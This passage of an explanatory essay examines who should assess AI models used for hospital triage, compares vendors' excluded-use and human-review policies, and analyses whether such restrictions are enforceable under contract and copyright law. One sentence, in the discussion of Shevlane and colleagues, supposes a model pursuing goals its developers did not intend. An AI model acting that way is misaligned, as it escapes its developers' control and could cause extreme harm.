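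Both works set aside the kind of failure at issue in triage, where an honest nurse relies on a wrong answer. Narayanan and Kapoor say their essay is mainly about misuse, and they exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they think "studying models makes sense". Shevlane and colleagues exclude models that perform important tasks incompetently, because existing accuracy tests suit that problem better.

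Separating these hazards resolves most of the apparent conflict. If a model can attack computer systems, every customer gets that ability, so it makes sense for the provider to test for it once, before release. Reliability at triage depends on the setting as well as the model, so the provider can find some errors by testing the model alone, but someone still has to examine the triage desk where it is used.

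They do disagree about misuse, mostly over how much to conclude from a test and where to put the defences. Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities were enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued goals its developers had not intended. Narayanan and Kapoor think capabilities are weaker evidence of danger. They argue that a would-be bioterrorist can find the information online, and that the hard part is obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. They were writing about the much weaker models of early 2024. They still want testers to keep probing new models for early warning of what attackers will be able to do, and Shevlane and colleagues accept that no test of a model can capture every risk that comes from the world around it.

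Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Wang and colleagues take a similar view, preferring rules about uses except for catastrophic risks, where waiting for harm to appear may mean acting too late.

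### What it costs to split the work

As a rule of thumb, economists who study law assign liability to the "least-cost avoider", the party that can reduce a harm most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on Shavell's 1987 analysis of accident law, adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party left without liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. Liability therefore need not fall on one party alone. The provider may be able to test the model most cheaply, while the hospital may be able to observe its own nurses most cheaply.

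Suppose that 200 hospitals want the same triage product, and that a full assessment would cost each of them $100,000. Much of that work would be identical at every hospital. If the provider could do the shared part once for $2 million, each hospital would be left with $20,000 of local checks.

| Arrangement | Provider spends | Each hospital spends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hospital tests alone | $0 | $100,000 | $20 million |
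| The provider does the shared part | $2 million | $20,000 | $6 million |
| The provider does the shared part but keeps the results secret | $2 million | $100,000 | $22 million |

The provider could recover its $2 million by charging each hospital $10,000, and each hospital would still pay $30,000 instead of $100,000. Before that fee, each hospital saves $80,000 on testing, so it takes 25 hospitals to cover the cost of the shared test. A developer with only ten hospitals would spend $2 million to save them $800,000. On these figures, the worry about small developers is justified, and they would do better to pool their tests or leave the work to their customers.

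Secrecy gives the worst result in the table because a hospital that can't inspect the provider's evidence has to produce its own. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) say that leading developers disclose too little about their testing for anyone else to verify their safety claims. A poor handover can cause a similar problem even when the provider means to be open. The provider might report average accuracy when the hospital needs to know about missed emergencies, or test one version of the model and supply another.

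The hospitals may also differ more than the shared test allowed for. KATE, a triage system, was 78.5% accurate for adults but only 67.1% for children, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. A children's hospital that relied on results mostly from adults would overestimate the system's accuracy for its own patients.

Sharing an assessment can still save money even if the results don't apply to many of the hospitals. If half the hospitals did their $20,000 of local checks, found that the shared results didn't apply to them and then paid for a full assessment, the total would be $16 million, still less than if every hospital had tested alone. The greater danger is that a hospital won't discover that the shared results don't apply to it. Suppose $20,000 pays for checks on 300 ordinary patients. If none of them is a missed emergency, the hospital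 can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate of missed emergencies is below about 1 in 100, whereas its limit was 1 in 10,000. Cheap local checks can reveal that a product is badly wrong for a hospital, but they can't establish that it is safe there. Most of the evidence for safety would still have to come from the shared test, so that test needs to include hospitals like this one.

The hospital's supply chain includes both a software firm and the model's developer, although the example has so far treated "the provider" as one company. The software firm sells the triage product, so it is better placed than the developer to run the shared triage test with several of its hospital customers. The developer would supply what it knows about the model and give notice of updates.

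*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes dividing liability in much the same way. Whoever controls a layer of the system would be liable for failures in it. A downstream company would not be responsible for layers it can't control, even if it were recorded as the owner of the whole system. The developer would be liable for a bad update, the software firm for bad instructions and the hospital for an unstaffed night shift. Liability is harder to assign when several layers contribute to a failure. If an update makes the model's answers longer and a hurried nurse stops reading them to the end, all three layers have contributed. Wang and colleagues warn that once someone has adapted a model and built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate who was responsible for what.

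### Two surveys of experts

Experts tend to favour assessment by providers, at least for large-scale risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that providers of the largest models could take. The experts judged each measure against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before deployment would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that third-party audits would be. In written comments, several experts said the value of an assessment depends heavily on who does it, and some feared that companies assessing themselves would lean towards release. Views on prohibiting high-stakes applications were mixed.

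These figures are weaker evidence about triage than they seem. The assessments were checks for foreseeable misuse and dangerous capabilities, which are closer to what Shevlane and colleagues propose than to testing a triage system where nurses use it. Every measure on the list was for providers, so the experts could not say that deployers would do the job better. They also had to assume that each measure was legally required, carried out well and overseen by a competent regulator, and the survey left costs aside. This excluded most of the practical objections to a provider's duty. Only a quarter of the 303 people whom Uuk and colleagues approached completed the survey, and 7.9% of those who did worked in industry.

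A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), did compare the parties. It asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds in late 2025, and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. On a responsibility scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored similarly. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3 for most risks. Deployers were rated moderate to high across many of the risks.

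Saeri and colleagues warn that spreading responsibility so widely could mean that nobody acts on it. They also acknowledge that their single rating of responsibility did not separate who could act from who should. For triage, these may be different parties. Only the hospital can watch its nurses at work, but a patient might reasonably think that the companies selling the technology should pay for most of the testing.

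### Recent proposals

People who want to put the duty on developers tend to argue from what the models can do. Kierans and colleagues propose that developers of the most advanced models document how they manage risks, let outsiders verify the documents, and accept a wider duty of care, because such models can be dangerous whatever use their makers intended. As a warning, they cite research on the Japanese nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when companies followed formal procedures while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A provider could likewise comply with a duty to assess by running only the tests it expected its system to pass.

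The case for having deployers make the assessment is that a system's effects depend on its setting. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that providers can publish general measurements, but that a model that looks fair in one use may harm people in another, depending on whom it affects and how an organisation builds it into its decisions. Terren would have the review cover the organisation as well, including how it trains its staff and whether people can challenge its decisions. A hospital, for example, can supply most of the facts for such a review, but it is a poor judge of whether its own management is cutting corners.

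Small deployers may lack the skill to make the assessment. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* says that many health organisations have neither the experts nor the money to evaluate AI tools, and concludes that they need help to build that capacity. This would take years, and hospitals are buying the tools now. Lawmakers have so far asked little of deployers, at least on systemic risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted only three provisions on assessing such risk that apply to deployers.

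Outside assessors could avoid some of the conflicts of interest. Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead the search for ways to misuse a model, since third parties have less to lose from finding one. They also caution about funding, noting that until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations. To assess a model used for triage, an outsider would need access to both the model and the hospital, and whoever grants that access can limit what the outsider sees. If the provider also pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to please the provider.

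None of these proposals stops a provider from avoiding the work altogether. A provider that had to test every use it allowed could forbid triage in its terms, at almost no cost. A hospital that used the system for triage anyway would do so without the provider's evidence.

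## What excluded-use clauses say and what they do

By the 1990s, software licences often had a paragraph disclaiming "high risk activities" such as running nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life-support machines. Similar wording later appeared in cloud contracts and AI policies. The parts of such a clause have different effects, and a customer who reads it quickly may think the vendor has forbidden a use when it has only declined to vouch for it.

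### The parts of the clause

In an undated software licence titled *License Agreement*, the vendor states that it did not design or intend the software for controlling aircraft or air traffic, or for building or running a nuclear facility. The vendor then disclaims any warranty that the software is fit for those uses, and the customer promises that it "will not knowingly use or license the Software for such purposes".

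The design statement gives the customer notice. If the hospital's contract stated that the model was not designed for triage, the hospital would find it hard to argue that the provider had led it to expect otherwise. But the statement alone doesn't stop the hospital from using the model for triage.

The warranty disclaimer is meant to remove an implied warranty that the product is fit for the buyer's purpose. American law may add this warranty to a sale when the seller knows that purpose and knows that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. The disclaimer is largely redundant in the *License Agreement*, because an earlier paragraph excludes all warranties for all uses. The hospital could still use the model for triage, but it would have fewer grounds for a legal claim if the model failed.

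Only the customer's promise forbids anything. A hospital that made this promise and then used the software for triage would break the contract. It would also lose the right to use the software, because any failure to comply ends this licence immediately, though a court might not enforce such terms. Because the promise includes the word "knowingly", a firm that sold the hospital a note-taking tool would not break it if the firm had no idea that nurses were triaging patients with the tool.

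Some vendors add an indemnity, under which the customer pays if someone else sues the vendor. The *License Agreement* has none, but Klyman quotes one from Meta's licences for its Llama models, which requires users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against third-party claims related to their use. If a patient sued Meta over a triage decision made with Llama, the hospital would have to cover the claim. The duty isn't limited to forbidden uses, so it would apply even if the hospital had followed every rule.

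Many clauses contain no promise by the customer. Law Insider's *Common use of High Risk Activities Clause in Contracts*, a page from a database of contract wording, shows six versions found in 18 contracts, and each consists only of a design statement. Law Insider's *RISK USES Sample Clauses* includes a longer clause in which the software company Micro Focus warns that its software is not fault tolerant, disclaims any warranty of fitness, and rejects liability for "high-risk situations". An air traffic authority that ran its radar displays on this software would not break the clause, but it would have little recourse against the company if the displays failed.

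### From nuclear plants to chat models

Google's *Acceptable Use Policy* for one of its online services turns the same list into a ban, forbidding customers to use the service for high-risk activities such as nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support. Terms for Google services sold through Carahsoft, a reseller to the US government, also require customers to stop their end users from using the services this way.

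Meta included a broader version in the licence for Llama 2, its 2023 open-weight model. Users had to agree not to use the model for activities that risked death or injury, including operating "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". Klyman points out that Meta didn't define critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. A robotics company that used Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot might therefore have broken the licence. The older clauses rarely left this doubt because they named uses a company could easily recognise, such as running a nuclear plant.

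AI policies also cover deliberate misuse, which the older clauses mostly ignored. Vendors in the 1990s worried that their software might fail while an honest customer was using it. Anthropic's policy of November 2026 forbids customers to use Claude to disrupt power grids, water treatment or emergency services. It lets them use Claude to control industrial equipment that could injure someone, but only under three conditions. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic, and something other than the model must enforce any limits on speed, pressure or dose. The older clauses set no such conditions on the equipment around the software.

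### Prohibited, conditional and disclaimed uses

Vendors can prohibit a risky use, allow it with safeguards, or disclaim it, which means warning customers that they rely on the product at their own risk. The consequences for a hospital that wants to use a model for triage are quite different:

| Vendor's treatment of triage | What the vendor requires | Can the hospital go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | The customer must not use the model for triage | Only if it negotiates a different contract |
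| Conditional | A qualified person must review each recommendation | Yes, as long as it meets the condition |
| Disclaimed | Nothing, but the vendor doesn't promise that the model is fit for triage | Yes, at its own risk |

Google has treated medical uses in all three ways. In March 2023, it told users of its experimental AI services not to rely on them for medical, legal or financial advice. This is worded as an instruction but appears under the heading "Disclaimers", so it reads more like a warning than a ban.

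Google's generative AI policy later made human supervision a condition for automated decisions in healthcare, employment and housing that could harm people's rights, according to All Global News' *Google AI in High-Risk Domains*. ConductAtlas' 2026 summary, *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, describes the same rule.

But Google banned medical uses outright for developers who build on its Gemini models. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* of May 2024 forbade use "in clinical practice, to provide medical advice", or in any way that needs approval from a medical device regulator. The April 2025 version still banned use in clinical practice and for medical advice.

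Developers had to follow both the Gemini terms and the general policy. A hospital that read only the general policy might have concluded that triage was allowed if a nurse supervised it, but the Gemini terms prohibited it even then.

### How the vendors compare

The large AI companies mostly require human review for medical, legal and employment decisions. Anthropic's November 2026 policy requires it when Claude performs triage, prepares legal documents for someone to sign, ranks job applicants or sets a worker's hours. OpenAI's policy of 29 October 2025 barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in 13 areas, including law, medicine and employment. OpenAI's current version, in force since 20 November 2026, still requires human review for high-stakes medical actions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that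 the update also covered government work in national security, law enforcement and intelligence.

The companies differ on who must review the output. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, reports that in October 2025 OpenAI forbade tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Anthropic asks for a reviewer with the training or experience to judge the output, and for a licence only where the law requires one. It drops the review requirement for a few decisions that wholly favour the person affected. For example, an insurer can let Claude approve a claim without human review, but a person has to review a refusal or a reduced payment.

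The companies treat weapons more strictly. Anthropic generally forbids customers to use Claude to design weapons or develop software for aiming and firing them. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI's policies also warn against weapons development. According to Klyman, Amazon's policy named weapons in April 2024, but Google's did not. Klyman also lists Amazon among the companies that restricted some kinds of surveillance, but not among the five that restricted legal and financial advice.

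In October 2025, OpenAI listed critical infrastructure among 13 areas where customers could automate high-stakes decisions only if a person reviewed them. Google's terms for its older services excluded use in the most dangerous facilities altogether.

Microsoft licenses Phi-2 under the standard open-source MIT licence, which disclaims all warranties but restricts no uses. A hospital that used Phi-2 for triage would therefore face a warranty disclaimer like the one in the 1990s clause, but would not have to promise anything. Microsoft's cloud services have separate terms.

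Published terms may also differ from what large customers sign. Klyman notes that commercial customers can negotiate their own restrictions, which usually stay private. So the public may think a use is forbidden when a customer has permission for it, or that a model has no restrictions when its paying users have agreed to some.

### Klyman's count

Klyman's study is the broadest comparison of these policies, though it describes them as they stood in April 2024. He started from an existing list of AI developers and looked for binding restrictions in each company's terms of service, then in the licence for its main model, then in any other document these referred to. He read the resulting 30 policies line by line, listed the 127 distinct restrictions they contained, and recorded which policies mentioned each one.

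| Subject | Policies that name it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

Fewer policies mentioned child sexual abuse material (21) than misinformation. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of the harm. Uses in which an honest customer might rely on a wrong answer, such as medical advice, were listed much less often than the most common categories.

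Companies left out of these low counts may still have restricted the same uses. Klyman counted a restriction only if the policy used nearly the same words as the category, so a policy could restrict weapons indirectly through a rule against violence and not be counted. All 30 policies also banned illegal content, which would cover many of the uses they didn't name. But the sample leaves out developers with no policy, so it probably overstates how common restrictions were across the industry.

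The number of restrictions in a developer's policy is also a poor guide to how strict the developer is in practice. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions, OpenAI's 46 and Perplexity's 12. Developers of open-weight models listed more restrictions on average than developers of closed ones, 24.5 compared with 20, even though they often can't see what users do with a downloaded model. Klyman suggests that a long list may be less of a burden for them because they can't enforce it against individuals.

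Anthropic's policy has changed a good deal since then. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compares the versions of September 2025 and November 2026. General prohibitions grew from 14 sections to 15, and seven broad categories of high-risk use became 11 named areas plus six kinds of physical action. The high-risk list no longer includes automated publishing of news and media content, which had required human review under the earlier version. These totals count headings in one company's policy, so they can't be compared with Klyman's 127.

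### Whether a test stands behind the clause

An excluded-use clause might reflect something the provider has learned. If a provider had tested its model on triage and found that it missed too many emergencies, banning that use would be sensible, and other hospitals would want to know the reason. But the provider may instead have copied the clause from another contract, and the hospital usually can't tell which from the wording.

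The older clauses look copied. The six versions on Law Insider's page differ mainly in details such as whether the vendor wrote "weapon systems" or "weapons systems", so it is unlikely that each vendor wrote its clause after investigating how its own product would behave in a nuclear plant.

AI developers also copy rules from one another. Klyman cites a count of more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that used Meta's Llama 2 licence. Reuse makes the rules more consistent, but he warns that it also makes developers less likely to think about each one. In his comparison, the policies of BigCode, BigScience and Databricks matched on more than 90% of the 127 categories. BigCode and BigScience both used versions of a licence with a standard set of restrictions, which probably explains much of the overlap.

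But high agreement doesn't always indicate copying, because Klyman's measure also counts it as agreement when both policies lack a restriction. The American company Together had seven restrictions, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. If those two lists had nothing in common, the policies would differ on 13 categories and still agree on the other 114, or about 90%.

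Developers sometimes try to enforce a restriction through the model itself. Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid "unqualified advice" on medicine, law and finance, which matched the restrictions in its licence. Klyman describes similar training and data filtering at OpenAI. This shows that the developers took those restrictions seriously, but a hospital cannot judge how accurate a model's medical answers would be from its tendency to refuse medical questions.

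Other restrictions are based on what customers have done. Anthropic says its 2026 update drew on misuse it had seen over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. This is real evidence, but it concerns malicious users. For healthcare and legal guidance, Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy*, an earlier announcement, gave a more general reason: decisions in these areas can have serious consequences for people and need specialist knowledge. That reason would justify human review even if Anthropic had never tested Claude on patients.

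Lawyers often see these terms as a way to limit liability. Baker Donelson noted that OpenAI's tools would answer medical and legal questions the same way after the October 2025 change, and concluded that the new wording was essentially an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability for the answers. The new wording may also have made some customers more careful. But the product hadn't changed, so the wording wasn't a sign that the model had become less suitable for medicine.

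Some terms leave the assessment to the customer. In May 2024, Google told developers using Gemini to lower the model's safety settings only if this was "necessary and appropriate" for their use. By April 2025, it was telling them they were responsible for working out which safety settings and fact-checking tools their use needed. Anthropic tells customers who connect Claude to machinery that they should assess what could go wrong, who could be hurt and how much control they keep over the model.

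### Selling to the sector anyway

A vendor can restrict a use of its product in a sector and still sell to that sector. Carahsoft sells Google services to the US government, which runs air traffic control, under terms that exclude high-risk activities. Under those terms, an aviation agency could use the services for email but not for radar. Anthropic likewise states that its policy doesn't rule out any industry as such. It can sell Claude to a hospital for writing discharge letters and restrict its use for triage.

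In October 2025, OpenAI forbade customers to use its models to provide tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Three months later it launched ChatGPT Health, which answers consumers' health questions directly. The launch didn't breach the policy, which binds OpenAI's customers rather than OpenAI. The company may also have good reason to trust a product it built and tested more than one built by a customer. A hospital therefore can't infer from the restriction that OpenAI considers its models unfit for health questions.

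Vendors can also remove a restriction when it gets in the way of business. Klyman notes that OpenAI reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Forbidding a use can also drive away customers. Klyman adds that cautious corporate lawyers may steer their companies towards models without use restrictions, which gives developers a reason not to adopt any.

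### Triage under two clauses

Suppose the hospital builds its triage screen on Gemini under Google's terms of April 2025. Emergency care is clinical practice, so the hospital would break the terms as soon as it used the screen, even though a nurse checks every ranking and the hospital has 30,000 test cases without a missed emergency. The hospital could ask Google for a different contract, and its results might help persuade the company, but the quoted ban does not provide for this.

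Under Anthropic's policy of November 2026, the hospital can use Claude as long as it meets the conditions on human review and disclosure. Its compliance can change from one shift to the next, because the nurse "must meaningfully review" each recommendation. An experienced nurse who considers each ranking meets that condition, but one who accepts them all unread probably doesn't, even if every ranking turns out to be right.

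Small design changes could take the screen outside these requirements. Anthropic exempts summaries that don't recommend anything, so Claude could condense the nurse's notes and leave the ranking to her. It also exempts a fixed rule that Claude applies without judging the patient. The design that only lets Claude suggest a higher priority would probably still need review, because Anthropic's exemption for favourable decisions covers granting access to a health service but doesn't mention triage priority. Moving one patient up the queue also makes others wait longer.

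Anthropic doesn't require the hospital to test any of these designs before using them on patients. It cautions that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases" and leaves the hospital to find out whether they suit triage. A hospital could meet every condition for triage with a model that missed one emergency in six, as long as a qualified nurse reviewed each ranking and patients knew about the AI.

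## Whether a vendor can enforce a use restriction in court

Suppose the hospital accepts terms that forbid triage and uses the model for triage anyway. No patient is harmed, but the vendor finds out and sues. The vendor must show that the hospital agreed to the terms, that the terms cover what the nurses did, and that the hospital is the right party to sue. The court must then decide what the breach cost the vendor and whether to order the hospital to stop.

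Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a use restriction by early 2025, even after clear breaches. The licences for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, contain terms that would prohibit making fake sexual images of real people, but users made them anyway. The developers did not sue, but the San Francisco City Attorney used California's law on unfair business practices to sue the owners of websites that made such images with altered models.

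Predictions about a triage case are therefore based on older disputes over software and websites. Most of these are American, and English and EU law would treat some of the steps differently.

### The agreement and the people it binds

American courts enforce online terms fairly readily. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, enforces terms that users have to click to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. Sign-in pages that tell users that continuing means accepting the terms fall in between. A hospital that buys a model for its emergency department will normally have signed a contract, so the vendor should easily be able to show that the hospital agreed to the terms. This would be harder to show if a nurse had used a free chatbot without an account. In 2024 a California court rejected Meta's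 claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because Bright Data could do so without logging in to an account covered by Meta's terms.

The vendor must then show that the hospital broke a promise. A statement that the vendor did not design the model for triage is not enough. A ban on use "in clinical practice", like the one in Google's 2025 terms for Gemini, plainly covers an emergency department. Anthropic's requirement of meaningful human review is harder to enforce, because the vendor would need evidence of how nurses reviewed the model's rankings. Records showing that they accepted most rankings within two seconds might be enough. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to scrutinize vague restrictions more closely and to be most likely to enforce very specific ones.

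A contract also binds only the people who made it. If the hospital agreed to the software firm's terms but never to the model developer's, the developer may have a claim against the firm but none against the hospital. The software firm's contract with the hospital could avoid this problem by giving the developer the right to enforce the restriction. American and English law both let an outsider enforce a promise if the parties intended that. A copyright owner can enforce the copyright even against someone who never agreed to a contract.

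### Conditions and covenants

Vendors have other reasons to prefer a copyright claim. The Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) compares the remedies:

| | Breach of contract | Copyright infringement |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Generally the vendor's actual loss | The vendor's loss and the infringer's profits, or a sum set under the statute, up to $150,000 per work |
| Other remedies | Depend on contract law and the contract itself | Injunctions, seizure of infringing copies, costs and lawyers' fees |
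| Possible defendants | The parties to the contract | Anyone who infringes, including people further down the chain |

The vendor can sue for copyright infringement only if the use restriction is a condition of the licence rather than a covenant. A condition limits the permission that the licence gives, so a customer who breaks it may be copying the software without permission. A covenant is a promise, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

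The Federal Circuit's *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) shows how a licence term can become a condition. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for the chips that control model trains. Its open-source licence let anyone copy, change and distribute the program "provided that" they marked their changes and met other requirements. Matthew Katzer's company used parts of DecoderPro in a competing product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes.

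The trial court thought that Katzer had at most broken a contract, and refused to order him to stop while the case continued. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed, pointing out that "provided that" usually introduces a condition under California law. The requirements also served an economic purpose, because they led people who received a copy back to Jacobsen's project, where they might help to improve it. The court added that restrictions like these might be meaningless without injunctions, since nobody could reliably calculate the damages. It sent the case back without deciding whether Jacobsen should get his injunction. The Federal Circuit dismissed a later appeal in a one-sentence order, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2010), because the parties had agreed to end it.

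*MDY* is closer to the triage case because it involved a restriction on how people used software. MDY sold a program called Glider that played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft for its users. Blizzard's terms banned such programs. Since a computer copies the game's software into its memory during play, Blizzard argued that anyone who played while breaking the ban was copying without permission, and that MDY was liable for helping them. The trial court agreed and entered judgment for $6.5 million on this and Blizzard's other claims.

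The Ninth Circuit reversed the copyright ruling because nothing in Blizzard's terms made the licence depend on obeying the ban. Delaware law, which governed the contract, treats unclear terms as covenants rather than conditions where possible, because someone who breaks a condition can forfeit all their rights.

Blizzard's claim would have failed even if the licence had been better worded. The court held that breaching a licence infringes copyright only if the breach involves something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. It used an example from an earlier case, where a licence allows someone to make one copy of a book but forbids them to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would infringe copyright, but reading the last ten pages would only break the contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading. The court warned that without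 this rule, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

The court still upheld MDY's liability under a separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for selling a tool that got around Blizzard's detection software. It also sent back for trial the claim that MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts with its players.

Using a model for triage is much more like reading a book than copying it. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the hospital doesn't copy it at all. If the hospital has downloaded the model, its computer copies the model into memory, but the computers of Glider's users also copied the game into memory, and the court in *MDY* held that those users didn't infringe copyright. A vendor could follow *Jacobsen* and license the model "provided that" the customer doesn't use it for triage, but under *MDY* a breach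 would probably still be a matter for contract law.

A developer would have a better chance of enforcing a licence term about sharing the model, such as a requirement that anyone who passes on a copy include the original restrictions. Distribution is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, so this term resembles the ones that Katzer broke. The claim would still depend on whether the developer owns a copyright in the model.

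### Whether anyone owns a copyright in a model

Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers hold copyright in their models' output. American copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office stated in 2023 that it would not register work that a machine produces without human creative input. That probably rules out copyright in most of what a model writes. Many developers also assign to the user whatever rights they have in the output.

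The same reasoning may apply to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The developer chooses the training data and method, but an automated process sets each number. Henderson and Lemley compare the developer's role to that of someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist. They add that weights are functional, since a model's weights amount to a procedure for turning an input into an output, and American copyright doesn't protect procedures.

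One objection is that courts already protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though hardly anyone can read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas no person writes a model's weights. The distinction is reasonable, though a court might give more credit than they do to the human choices that go into training.

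The developer could instead claim copyright in the training data, but it usually doesn't own the data. It might claim copyright in the collection as a whole, but a collection that includes nearly everything on the internet involves little creative selection. Arguing that the model contains protected works would also be awkward for a developer that is defending itself against authors who say the same thing. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but users can often replace it with another program.

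European law might help developers slightly more than American law. Since 1996 the EU has protected substantial investment in assembling a database, even when the selection isn't creative, and the United States has no equivalent right. A developer would still have to show that copying the weights takes a substantial part of that database. Britain's 1988 copyright statute also went further than American law by recognising the person who made the necessary arrangements for some computer-generated works as their author. A developer could try to bring model weights under that rule.

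### Whether copyright law blocks the contract claim

If the vendor can't sue for infringement, it can still sue for breach of contract. In the United States, contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that create rights equivalent to those in copyright. A hospital could argue that the contract gives the vendor control that Congress chose not to grant.

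American courts disagree about whether copyright law pre-empts contractual restrictions on use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only those who agree to it. Many courts have followed that decision. In 2022, the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law pre-empted its claim.

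Two years later, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data. He objected that X was trying to create a private copyright system through terms it had imposed on hundreds of millions of users.

These decisions threaten some AI restrictions more than others. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on using a model's output to build a competitor are the least likely to survive, because such bans try to control copying and also restrict competition. A ban on triage is more likely to survive, since a court could see it as protecting patients. Judge Alsup also said that he was not dealing with a negotiated contract between two sophisticated parties, so his reasoning would be less useful to a large hospital that negotiated its contract with the vendor than to a member of the public.

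Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract term on grounds of public policy. Henderson and Lemley say that blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis are arguably harmful to society, especially if many vendors adopt them. The hospital could make the same argument about triage if it could show that the model caught emergencies its nurses missed.

The clash between federal and state law doesn't arise in England, and the EU's highest court has been more accepting of contracts that restrict use. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison site had taken flight data from Ryanair's website in breach of the website's terms. The court held that if neither copyright nor the special database right protected the data, the EU's database law did not prevent Ryanair from restricting use of the data by contract. National contract law would decide whether the restriction was valid.

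### Why the damages are close to zero

Assume the vendor wins all of these arguments. Contract damages are meant to put it in the position it would have been in if the hospital had kept its promise. Suppose the hospital triages 70,000 patients a year with the model and pays the vendor $0.50 for each, or $35,000. Running the model for those patients costs the vendor $15,000, so it makes $20,000. If the hospital had obeyed the contract, the vendor would have made nothing from triage, so the breach left it $20,000 better off.

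A court might award a token sum, such as a dollar. The vendor could also claim the cost of investigating the breach, if it could show that the breach caused that cost and the contract didn't exclude it. It might argue that the hospital had put the vendor's reputation at risk, but it would have little evidence of harm if no patient was hurt and no newspaper reported the story. Blizzard was in a stronger position because it said it spent $940,000 a year answering complaints about programs such as Glider. In *Jacobsen*, both sides accepted that contract damages might be impossible to calculate.

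The result could change if the vendor sold a separate licence for triage. If that licence cost $100,000 a year, the vendor could claim the $65,000 difference between that price and what the hospital paid. The hospital would reply that it would never have bought the licence at that price. A vendor that forbids triage altogether has no such price to cite.

Vendors can try to avoid the problem by writing a fixed sum into the contract, payable on breach. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss and refuse if it is a penalty. A vendor that expects to lose nothing would have difficulty meeting that test. English law may be more favorable to vendors. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, English courts have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest in having the promise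 kept. A vendor could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping its model away from emergency patients, even if a breach costs it nothing.

### What an injunction would add

An injunction would order the hospital to stop using the model for triage, and a hospital that disobeyed could face fines for contempt of court. A vendor that cares about safety would value an injunction far more than a token payment, because it could end the use before anyone was hurt.

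Before granting an injunction, American judges normally ask whether the claimant faces harm that money can't repair, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what the public interest requires. The difficulty of calculating damages helps the vendor, as it helped Jacobsen. But the people most at risk from bad triage are the patients, and the vendor has to show harm to itself. It could point to the lawsuits and bad publicity that could follow if the model missed an emergency. If the hospital had test results from 30,000 cases without a missed emergency, it could argue that the vendor's fears were speculative and that stopping would be worse for patients. A hospital that had done no testing would find it much harder to argue that continued use served the public interest.

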